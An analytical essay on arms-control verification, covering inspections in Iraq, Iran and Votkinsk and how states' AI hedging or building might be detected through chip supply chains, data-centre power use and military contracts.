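American agencies argued about Iraq's aluminium tubes for almost two years, but IAEA inspectors reached a conclusion within months of returning to Iraq because they could inspect the rocket plant.

Satellites and trade records often don't reveal what happens inside a facility. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes an American official who wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by themselves, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

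An actor that wants to be believed can supply the missing evidence by declaring what it owns and makes, letting inspectors count and take samples, and allowing cameras to run between visits. A declaration is useful even before anyone has checked it, because it makes later discoveries easier to interpret. If a country has supplied a list of its workshops and called it complete, an unlisted workshop that makes centrifuge rotors is strong evidence that the country is hiding something. The same discovery may mean little in a country that has never supplied a list.

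The actor also decides how much to show, and it may refuse for good reasons unrelated to a secret weapon.

### Detection and disclosure

Political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain why states accept inspection of some technologies and not others. Their theory uses distinguishability and integration, which they define by features an outsider can look up.

Distinguishability depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether factories develop and make them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish because merchant ships do not carry heavy guns and armour. Military uranium enrichment is hard to tell from civilian enrichment because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Integration depends on how many uses the technology has and how much each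 additional unit costs.

When permitted and prohibited activities look alike, an observer has to look more closely to tell whether a state is cheating. Allowing that closer look is riskier for the state if the technology is highly integrated with its other military and civilian work. An inspector checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones would also see how the country builds its other drones, and might learn trade secrets about their power systems. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear work is usually kept separate.

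| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets since 1970) | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **High integration** | Inspections are risky, but states can mostly do without them (warships, aircraft) | States need inspections that they cannot afford to allow (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

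Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and expect military AI to fall into it.

### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

No accepted list of military technologies existed, so Vaynman and Volpe made one. They included every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform since the Industrial Revolution, and checked the list against the text of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, supporting technologies such as communications, and means of production. They explain in an appendix that most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and overstated the support for the theory, because states had little reason to limit them anyway.

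The final set contained 24 technologies, five of which changed position over time, making 29 episodes. The researchers scored each episode for distinguishability and integration, then studied what states had agreed or failed to agree. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. Four of the five episodes in the dead zone produced no agreement, and the fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. All 16 episodes involving distinguishable but highly integrated technology produced some kind of agreement, although the victors of a war imposed three of these on the losers.

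Technologies that changed position are the most persuasive evidence because the countries involved stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

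Space weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting weapon. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and either repair or sabotage it. When the two countries discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

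The theory has some weaknesses as a guide to new cases. The same researchers scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, and only two episodes fall in the easiest corner of the table. American satellites had also become much better at counting silos, which could explain the missile example instead. Vaynman herself gave that explanation in an earlier article with Andrew Coe. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

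### When openness helps an enemy

The earlier article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), starts from the observation that cheating is not inherently hard to detect, because a state could always let others look everywhere. To explain why states so rarely do this, Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that might monitor it.

The monitored state will keep to a deal if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is

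[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward that the deal makes possible, which a cheater would lose. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the effort.

With invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitors have to catch at least 44% of attempts in each period if the secret effort has a 10% chance of success, and at least 76% if a more skilled state has a 15% chance. This fits the case of an advanced hedger, which needs much closer monitoring than a newcomer because it could finish so quickly.

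Closer monitoring also reveals where the monitored state is weak. Beyond some level of monitoring, the other state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If that level were 60% in the example, a deal would be possible with the newcomer but not with the skilled state. Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitored state could accept more monitoring.

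Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials wrongly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

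Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. Their account of Iraq's motives is convincing, but their conclusion about the war is less so. Inspectors had already reported correctly on the tubes before American forces invaded, and some American analysts were treating contrary evidence as deception.

A state may also refuse inspections to hide military weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen while France was relying on a British promise of protection. An analyst should therefore ask what else inspectors would see at a site before treating a refusal as evidence of a weapon.

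### Counting centrifuge parts in Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further than ordinary safeguards by having inspectors monitor the manufacture of centrifuges as well as the uranium inside them. Inspectors tracked rotor tubes and the bellows that join them in some designs. They also tracked uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from mined ore.

The table combines terms from *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), with a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The periods began in January 2016.

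| Term | Duration | What a breach or discrepancy could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance at ore mills and access to mines | 25 years | Uranium going to a secret plant |
| Surveillance of rotor and bellows production and storage | 20 years | Parts for centrifuges outside the declared plants |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | A move towards bomb-grade material |
| No work on uranium or plutonium metal | 15 years | Preparation of a weapon core |
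| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | Faster enrichment at a known plant |

The monitoring of Iran's centrifuge parts and uranium ore was due to outlast the limits on its enrichment. Iran could have expanded its programme lawfully once the limits expired, but inspectors would still have known how many centrifuges it could build.

The method resembles a company's stock check:

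expected stock = opening stock + rotors made − rotors installed − rotors confirmed broken

If Iran had started a year with 1,000 spare rotors, made 400, installed 250 and broken 50, inspectors should have found 1,100 at the end. A count of 1,020 would have left 80 missing, enough for about half of one 164-machine cascade, the linked group of centrifuges that Iran ran at its pilot plant. That shortfall would have been a good reason to search for another plant, but not a sign of an imminent bomb. To stop Iran from explaining away missing machines as breakages, the agreement required the IAEA to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it.

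The ore provided a second check. Making one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, if 0.3% uranium-235 remains in the waste. A secret plant that used Iran's own industry would therefore have left gaps in two separate accounts. The method could not detect rotors from an unknown workshop or ore from an unknown mine. A secret plant fed with uranium that Iran had already enriched would have needed much less new ore, although inspectors at the enrichment plants should have noticed the missing material.

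### What the inspectors lost

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement's extra monitoring. Cameras continued to record for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

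If inspectors returned to Iran, they could count the rotors they were shown, but they could not check that count against reliable figures for how many Iran had when monitoring stopped or how many it had made since. They could only estimate the most Iran might have made. If its workshops could make 100 rotors a month, each year without monitoring would add 1,200 to that upper limit, even if Iran had made none.

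Uranium accounting lasted longer. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that, shortly before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment activities remained under safeguards. Between 2021 and 2025, analysts could therefore estimate breakout time at the known plants quite well, but they had much less basis for ruling out a secret plant.

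Since the strikes, inspectors have also lost most of their accounting of Iran's uranium. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general told its board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in Iran during the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the uninspected Isfahan enrichment plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

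In a February 2026 letter, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and "acts of aggression", PBS reported. The IAEA replies that Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force, but has offered to consider Iran's concerns. It has also asked for "incremental steps" towards access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

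Coe and Vaynman's model fits this deadlock because if inspectors located the uranium, an attacker could use that information to target it. Smaller steps might help if they began with sites whose locations everyone already knows.

### The gates at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The longer-range SS-25 remained legal, but the Soviets assembled both missiles at the same plant in Votkinsk, and their first stages looked much alike. The plant could have kept making SS-20s under cover of legal SS-25 production.

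In the first round of negotiations, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place. Coe and Vaynman describe how American officials then realised they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American factories. The negotiators eventually agreed that inspectors would watch only the exits of one plant on each side.

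In July 1988, American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The United States also installed an X-ray scanner that could examine part of a missile inside its canister. The banned missile and the permitted one had different second stages, so an image of the right section could show which missile was leaving without revealing the whole design. Up to eight times a year, inspectors could also have a canister opened.

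Opening eight missiles a year would have been a useful deterrent but a weak check on its own. If 80 missiles had left in a year and ten had been SS-20s, opening eight at random would have given about a two in three chance of finding at least one. With a single SS-20 among the 80, the chance would have been only 10%. The scanner mattered because it could check every missile, but in March 1990 the Soviets sent some missiles out unscanned because of a dispute over how to operate it.

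The American negotiators accepted the risk that the Soviets might still hide some violations, for example by using another plant, because the arrangement would detect enough cheating without exposing American factories. The Soviet leaders had also reconsidered, concluding that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

The inspections at Votkinsk are a good model when a treaty bans an identifiable object and inspectors only need to recognise it. A hedger may own nothing that a treaty bans, so inspectors with a scanner at the gate could confirm what its factory makes, but not why it is making it.

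### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons each ban a whole class of weapon that civilian industry could help make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, provides for routine inspections of declared industrial plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not.

Vaynman and Volpe rate both technologies as hard to distinguish from civilian work, isolated within armed forces and deeply embedded in the civilian economy. The two differed mainly in what companies feared from inspections. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature industry with relatively few secrets for an inspector to steal, and many governments already inspected it for safety and pollution. Chemical companies also helped write the convention's rules, which let a site's owner lock away data and cover sensitive equipment while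 inspectors checked for banned chemicals.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left out verification because the Soviet Union would not accept it and because the equipment was already spreading through science and industry. The United States had given up its own biological weapons and saw little reason for the Soviets to keep theirs, a serious misjudgement. An attempt to add inspections failed in the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies, which depended on new discoveries, strongly opposed inspections.

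Biology also lacks a good equivalent of counting plutonium. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory could give away a small sample, grow more and still have the amount it had declared. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work from equipment, staff, records and spare capacity, which would expose much more of a company's business to them.

The comparison exposes a problem with the theory. Biology and chemistry have matching scores, but Vaynman and Volpe place only biology in the dead zone, after examining whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in the negotiations. Their reading of the history is reasonable, but a forecaster would not have known in advance which concerns would matter more. For a new technology, it would help to ask companies early which parts of their work they could show.

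### What the IAEA is allowed to look for

Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA verifies that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have clear authority over uranium in an enrichment plant, but much less over a team that tests explosives or designs a warhead without nuclear material. The agency can ask about such work if it has evidence of a link to undeclared material, as it did in Iran, but it has no general right to search military laboratories for signs of weaponization.

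The reasons for this limit are practical. Weaponization is easier to hide than enrichment, so Coe and Vaynman expect that inspectors checking for it might have to visit many military bases. Even a state with no nuclear ambitions would hesitate to allow that.

The 2015 agreement addressed part of this gap by banning Iran from certain work on explosives, detonators and computer models that could help it design a bomb, but it gave no clear procedure for checking compliance. In 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the agency's tools in this area were limited, and Russia argued that the agency had no mandate there.

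If the IAEA finds that all declared material is where it should be, the state is less likely to have diverted that material to a bomb. But the finding does little to distinguish a civilian programme from a hedge, because a hedging state can also comply fully. Levite and Dalton warn that a state could even use its dealings with the agency to claim that it had reached the nuclear threshold "legitimately".

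Levite and Dalton consider a ban on threshold status infeasible, but they want states that approach it to accept stricter transparency obligations. They also want suppliers of nuclear technology to demand credible assurances that a state will go no further. Suppliers would have the most leverage before the state has bought its reactors and enrichment equipment.

### What a sincere hedger could offer

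A hedger that has decided not to build can show that it has not taken certain steps and arrange for others to notice if it later does, but it cannot prove that it will never change its mind. The table lists some options.

| Step | What it would show | What the hedger would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Export or dilute enriched uranium that its reactors do not need | It has lengthened its own route to a weapon | Part of the option, and something to bargain with |
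| Let inspectors track rotors and ore continuously | Its declared industry is not supplying a secret plant | Secrecy that protects its workshops from sabotage or attack |
| Admit inspectors to military sites when they have a specific suspicion | That suspicion is false | Some secrets about its conventional forces |
| Buy reactor fuel abroad on long contracts | It does not need a large enrichment plant | Independence from foreign suppliers |
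| Accept these terms for decades | A later government would have to break them openly | Freedom to change policy quietly |

The first step, sending uranium abroad, is hardest for a state that hedges for leverage, because the uranium no longer worries other states once it is gone. A state that hedges as insurance against losing an ally may find this step easier, because it can keep its skilled staff and a modest plant while giving up the stock that would let it build a weapon within weeks.

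An offer of inspections or declarations is informative only if a builder would be less willing than a hedger to make it. Suppose 60% of hedgers would accept continuous monitoring of rotors, but only 10% of builders would. Acceptance would divide the odds that the state is building the capability by six, and refusal would slightly more than double them. Now suppose both fear an air strike, so only 20% of hedgers and 5% of builders would accept. Acceptance would still divide the odds by four, but refusal would raise them by only about a fifth. Threatening a state with attack can therefore make its refusals almost worthless as evidence.

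Some states have accepted inspections despite the risk of exposing secrets. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe find that these officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they were not secretly building a bomb, because this gave Moscow less reason to attack. Argentina and Brazil went further. Their presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Brazil still guarded its technology, putting panels around its centrifuges at Resende in 2004. The IAEA eventually agreed to inspect the plant without a full view of the machines.

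Other governments can make it easier for a state to accept inspections. They can let it cover equipment that does not affect the count, offer similar access to their own plants, or use an international agency that reports only whether the state has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that an outside monitor solves the problem only if both sides trust it. Iraq had good reason not to, since the CIA had used inspections to gather intelligence on the regime. Exploiting inspectors this way may produce useful intelligence about one country, but it also gives other states that are only hedging a legitimate reason to refuse inspections.

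## Reading AI chips, data centres and models

Developers train a large AI model on huge amounts of text and other data. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic AI needs, and can occupy a data centre full of them for months. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Analysts call the processing capacity for training and inference "compute", and often count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would do the same work.

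Before mapping these steps, an analyst has to decide which capability to look for. The American and Chinese armed forces both use AI already, so a search for "military AI" would find it in both countries. A better target is a specific system that could change the balance of power, such as a model that speeds up weapons research far beyond what rivals can manage. An actor would then be hedging if it were acquiring the means to make that system later, and building if it had decided to make it.

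### From chipmaking machines to armed forces

Only a few companies supply the early stages of the AI chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory.

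| Step | What outsiders can count | Civilian users | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Sales by very few suppliers | Makers of chips for phones, computers and AI | Very little about purpose |
| Memory and packaging | Output of a few companies | AI and cloud companies | Very little, but it limits how many accelerators exist |
| Accelerators | Production, sales and most owners | AI and cloud companies, universities | Hedging from commercial use, if a state stores them unused |
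| Power and data centres | Large sites, cooling equipment, electricity use | Almost every online business | Little, unless the armed forces control the site |
| Training runs | Number and size, mainly from what companies publish | AI developers | Training from inference, but not military from commercial work |
| Models | Test results and, with access, training data | Businesses, researchers, the public | Building from hedging, if the data are military |
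| Military deployment | Contracts, exercises, units, doctrine | Few or none | Building from hedging, better than any earlier step |

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, considers EUV machines relatively easy to trace because they have one maker and few buyers. But the production steps that are easiest to count are the least useful for judging purpose. Civilian users become scarce about halfway through a nuclear programme, at enrichment and plutonium separation, whereas in AI they remain numerous until the model is finished, and often afterwards.

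A chip's owner is also easier to identify than its user. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But cloud companies rent out their chips, so the owner of a data centre may not be the one training a model there.

### Why the amount of compute says little

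Commercial demand for AI chips is large enough to hide a military project in the totals. Investors had put more than $500 billion into new American AI data centres by June 2026, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A military project with 100,000 chips would use about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in that estimate, and more than 100,000 chips have no publicly known owner.

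Even a national crash programme might not be detectable from its spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, spending an average of about $230 billion a year on new hardware. Investors have already put more than twice that amount into American data centres. A change in who controls the hardware would be a clearer sign, such as a government order for several companies to pool it.

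Large training runs are also becoming ordinary. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. As these runs become common, they lose value as an indicator, just as Melman expected precision gyroscopes would if airliners came to need them.

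An operator can also change what a cluster (a group of accelerators that work together) is used for without altering the building. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Its electricity bill would be much the same for each of these uses.

Even the national totals are uncertain. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes conference data that put China's AI compute at 788 exaFLOPS by June 2025. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, so this is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Tao also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China holds roughly 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the world total at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, which would give China more than 2 million. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure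 Surge* (2025) gives China's target for 2025 as only 105 exaFLOPS, so the target and the reported total probably use different definitions.

Indirect signs of a build-up need the same care, because they can have other causes. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that buyers will wait longer for Chinese-made generators and transformers, and that this "will be a sign that China is quietly diverting components" to its own data centres. A worldwide construction boom would also lengthen the wait. If longer delays were 90% likely with diversion and 80% likely without it, seeing them would barely change the odds of diversion. Comparing delivery times for Chinese and foreign buyers of the same transformer would be more informative.

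### Technology, company and country

Hickey, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes the ambiguity mainly to the technology. The "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, meaning one useful across most of an economy. The dilemma is that states will adopt general-purpose models for their economic benefits, but the same models will also strengthen their armed forces, so rivals have to work out which use a state intends.

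Hickey applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to each part of a model's development. Algorithms rate very low, data low, compute low to medium, software medium and military hardware high. Some evidence within a category is stronger than the rest. Developers first train a model on a vast general collection of data, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for particular tasks. The general collection would look similar in a commercial and a military project, but a fine-tuning set full of satellite images of missile launchers would be strong evidence of a military purpose.

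Specialised equipment can also reveal an actor's intentions where a general AI model would not. The American Aegis missile defence system could stop short- and medium-range missiles but was much less useful against longer-range ones. Hickey argues that this limitation helped the United States show Russia in 2009 that it was defending against Iran. A more general AI model might adapt to both kinds of missile, although the interceptors would still have physical limits.

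Hickey also proposes measuring how much civilian improvement carries over into military improvement. If a 10% improvement in civilian models raises military capability by 2%, the conversion rate is 0.2. A rate near one would mean that almost any commercial advance was also a military one. Hickey judged the rate to be low in 2024 because models were unreliable and armed forces had barely adopted them. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement needs updating, but there is no agreed unit for either civilian or military improvement.

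Technology alone cannot explain why the United States worries more about China's chip industry than about Taiwan's, which is more advanced. Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, adds two factors: how far private companies are subordinate to the state, and how closely civilian and military industry are integrated. Where both are high, a foreign government has less reason to believe that a civilian buyer will keep a technology to itself.

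Kot turns this into a list of indicators at three levels. For a technology, the indicators are its inputs, capabilities, uses and deployment. For a company, they include military contracts, state ownership, subsidies and the backgrounds of its executives. For a country, they include a national strategy for combining civilian and military industry, and how often the armed forces adopt commercial inventions.

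Kot uses American export controls to test the argument. From 1996, American companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to Chinese civilian users without a licence, but the limit for military users was 2,000 million. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole of China. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on its Entity List for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712.

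These figures are a better measure of American suspicion than of Chinese conduct. Kot acknowledges that trade bargaining influenced the decision to list Huawei in 2019. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a separate list of Chinese military companies after a legal challenge. Some analysts suspected that the Pentagon wanted to avoid disclosing intelligence in court, so the removal did not settle whether Xiaomi had military ties.

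Civil-military integration is hard to measure, and Kot finds no scholarly consensus on how to do it. One possible measure is the share of military technology that comes from commercial companies. According to some accounts Kot cites, the United States mixes public and private defence innovation more deeply than China does. An analyst who treats high integration as evidence that China is building a strategic capability would therefore have to treat it as evidence that the United States is building one too. High integration mainly shows that a country could draw on civilian industry quickly if it decided to build.

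### What a hedge would look like

A state hedging in AI might own more computing capacity than it currently needs, stockpile chips and pay for domestic chip factories that could not compete commercially. China's government has endorsed a large expansion of computing centres. Strider, an intelligence company, describes this as part of a state-directed campaign for economic transformation and military modernisation. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data centre construction a national security imperative. Both governments see strategic value in computing capacity, but neither policy shows that a particular military system is waiting for a decision.

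Export controls have weakened some of these indicators. If 80% of hedging states stockpiled chips, compared with 10% of states that wanted them only for business, finding a stockpile would multiply the odds of a hedge by eight. But if a foreign supplier might cut off sales, perhaps 70% of the commercially minded states would stockpile too, and finding a stockpile would multiply the odds by only 1.14. The risk of a cutoff also gives those states a commercial reason to build a domestic chip factory.

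A large reserve of AI chips left unused for years under state control would be fairly good evidence of hedging, because a company would normally want to use its chips while they were competitive. AI chips become outdated quickly, unlike stored uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a new chip would do about 2.6 times as much work as a two-year-old chip for the same electricity.

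Data centres abroad make a state's AI capacity harder to count. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes agreements the United States announced in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An analyst would have to establish who could use the chips in a crisis before adding them to the host's or the United States' capacity. Hickey also expects some states to hedge with smaller models or by fine-tuning open ones, which anyone can download. Such a hedge would consist mostly of skilled people and leave little industrial evidence.

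An analyst can estimate something like a breakout time for a training run:

time = operations needed / (accelerators × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for common AI arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, training a model that needs 10²⁷ operations would take about 290 days on 100,000 H100s, or 29 days on a million. The owner of an existing commercial cluster could start without constructing anything, so the decision to train the model might come only weeks before it was finished.

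The formula covers only the period up to the end of training, much as nuclear breakout time covers only the period up to producing the fissile material. Armed forces still have to test the system, connect it to their networks and learn to rely on it. For *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers interviewed national security leaders, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact depended mainly on "the assimilation process".

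### Later signs of a build

Adoption leaves better evidence of military purpose than training does. A government that had decided to build would need security-cleared staff, protected computers, military data and realistic tests. It might also set up a site closed to commercial customers. As with nuclear militarization, any one of these could have another explanation, but several together would be hard to justify commercially.

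Contracts are the most accessible of these signs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the Chinese military, published in 2023 and 2024. The study, done for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that established defence organisations led this work, but newer suppliers and research institutions also appeared to play an important part. An award to a civilian company is much stronger evidence of military use than the company's chip purchases are.

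Even a contract can leave a system's purpose unclear. Defense One (2025) describes a contract awarded to PIESAT, a Chinese satellite-data company, for a virtual training system for drones. The system could prepare military drone operators or help the "research" vessels that increasingly appear near Taiwan. Knowing who bought it and what equipment came with it would help an analyst decide between these uses.

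American companies have also adapted general models for military work. Hickey reported in 2024 that Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. Tests like these show that a state is exploring a military use. Regular use in exercises, with trained staff and several years of funding, would be better evidence that the state had decided to depend on the system.

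Doctrine can show what armed forces hope to do with AI. RAND (2026) finds that the Chinese military treats AI as central to "intelligentization", its programme for bringing AI into operations and strategy, which is meant to help it match or surpass the American military by mid-century. But that goal is decades away, so it does not show which systems China is building now.

A government's silence about a doctrine is weaker evidence. China once promoted "military-civil fusion", its policy of combining civilian and military development, but the phrase caused friction with the United States. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in The Diplomat in 2026, argues that Beijing stopped talking about the policy without abandoning it. An analyst who counted mentions in official plans would have concluded that China was retreating from the policy, which may be wrong.

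New military commands can be informative if their tasks are specific. In April 2024 China created an Information Support Force to run military networks. Any modern military needs such networks, so the force is only weak evidence that China is building a particular AI system. A unit whose staff, budget and exercises all depended on one model would be much stronger evidence.

A secure site on its own is also poor evidence. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a vast military complex near Beijing could conceal an AI campus. Webster considers it a likely command centre and acknowledges no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would hide such evidence. The same reasoning made the theory about Iraq's aluminium tubes impossible to disprove. Until somebody finds power supplies, cooling or chip deliveries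 that a command centre would not need, a command centre explains the site at least as well as a hidden AI campus does.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to miss because their accelerators turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI finds large sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then estimates their power, compute and cost from satellite images, permits and company documents, according to its *Methodology*. The first 13 large American sites it covered held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the world total at the time.

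Coverage is much worse for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists only three Chinese sites out of 86, and warns that this reflects the limits of open sources, not where companies are building. An analyst who treated the list as complete would greatly underestimate China.

Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. At that size a data centre needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller centres resemble ordinary commercial buildings. The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

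Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They set a rough upper limit on hidden capacity by comparing the number of chips produced with the number traced to owners. Once analysts have traced as many chips as they can, about a million might remain unaccounted for. A discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project in its scenario, before allowing for detection. At 130 MW per 100,000 chips, that project would need nearly 2,000 MW.

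Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households. The chips would also run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they close. Utilities can look for this pattern on customers' meters. They can also compare the power entering a branch of the grid with the total on its meters, since a gap may reveal a hidden user.

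The number of false alarms determines whether this is practical. Very few American commercial buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts have such a steady load. A national model of about 492,000 buildings contained seven or eight, but a sample of 796 real buildings contained six. If that sample were representative, about 3,700 of the 492,000 would trigger the alarm. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the harder cases would require roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out.

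Utilities have used similar methods against electricity theft. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate illegal cannabis farms. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company eventually reduced annual theft by more than 80%.

At the other extreme, Parshall considers a single site that could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations within two years. It would need roughly 20,000 H100s and draw about 32 MW. Parshall assumes that only an industrial site drawing at least five times as much power could hide it. About fifty American sites draw that much, all in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining, so investigators would have a short list to check.

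These estimates depend on access to a country's grid data. They are promising for a government looking for an unauthorised project on its own territory, or for inspectors working with that government's consent. A foreign analyst looking for a project that the government was hiding would have to rely more on satellites, chip sales and human sources.

Power measurements can also help identify the work inside a known data centre. During training, many accelerators repeat the same cycle of calculation and data exchange together, so their power use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect such training within a workload that the operator has declared as inference. The measurements don't show whether the resulting model is for civilian or military use.

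### Verifying an agreement on AI development

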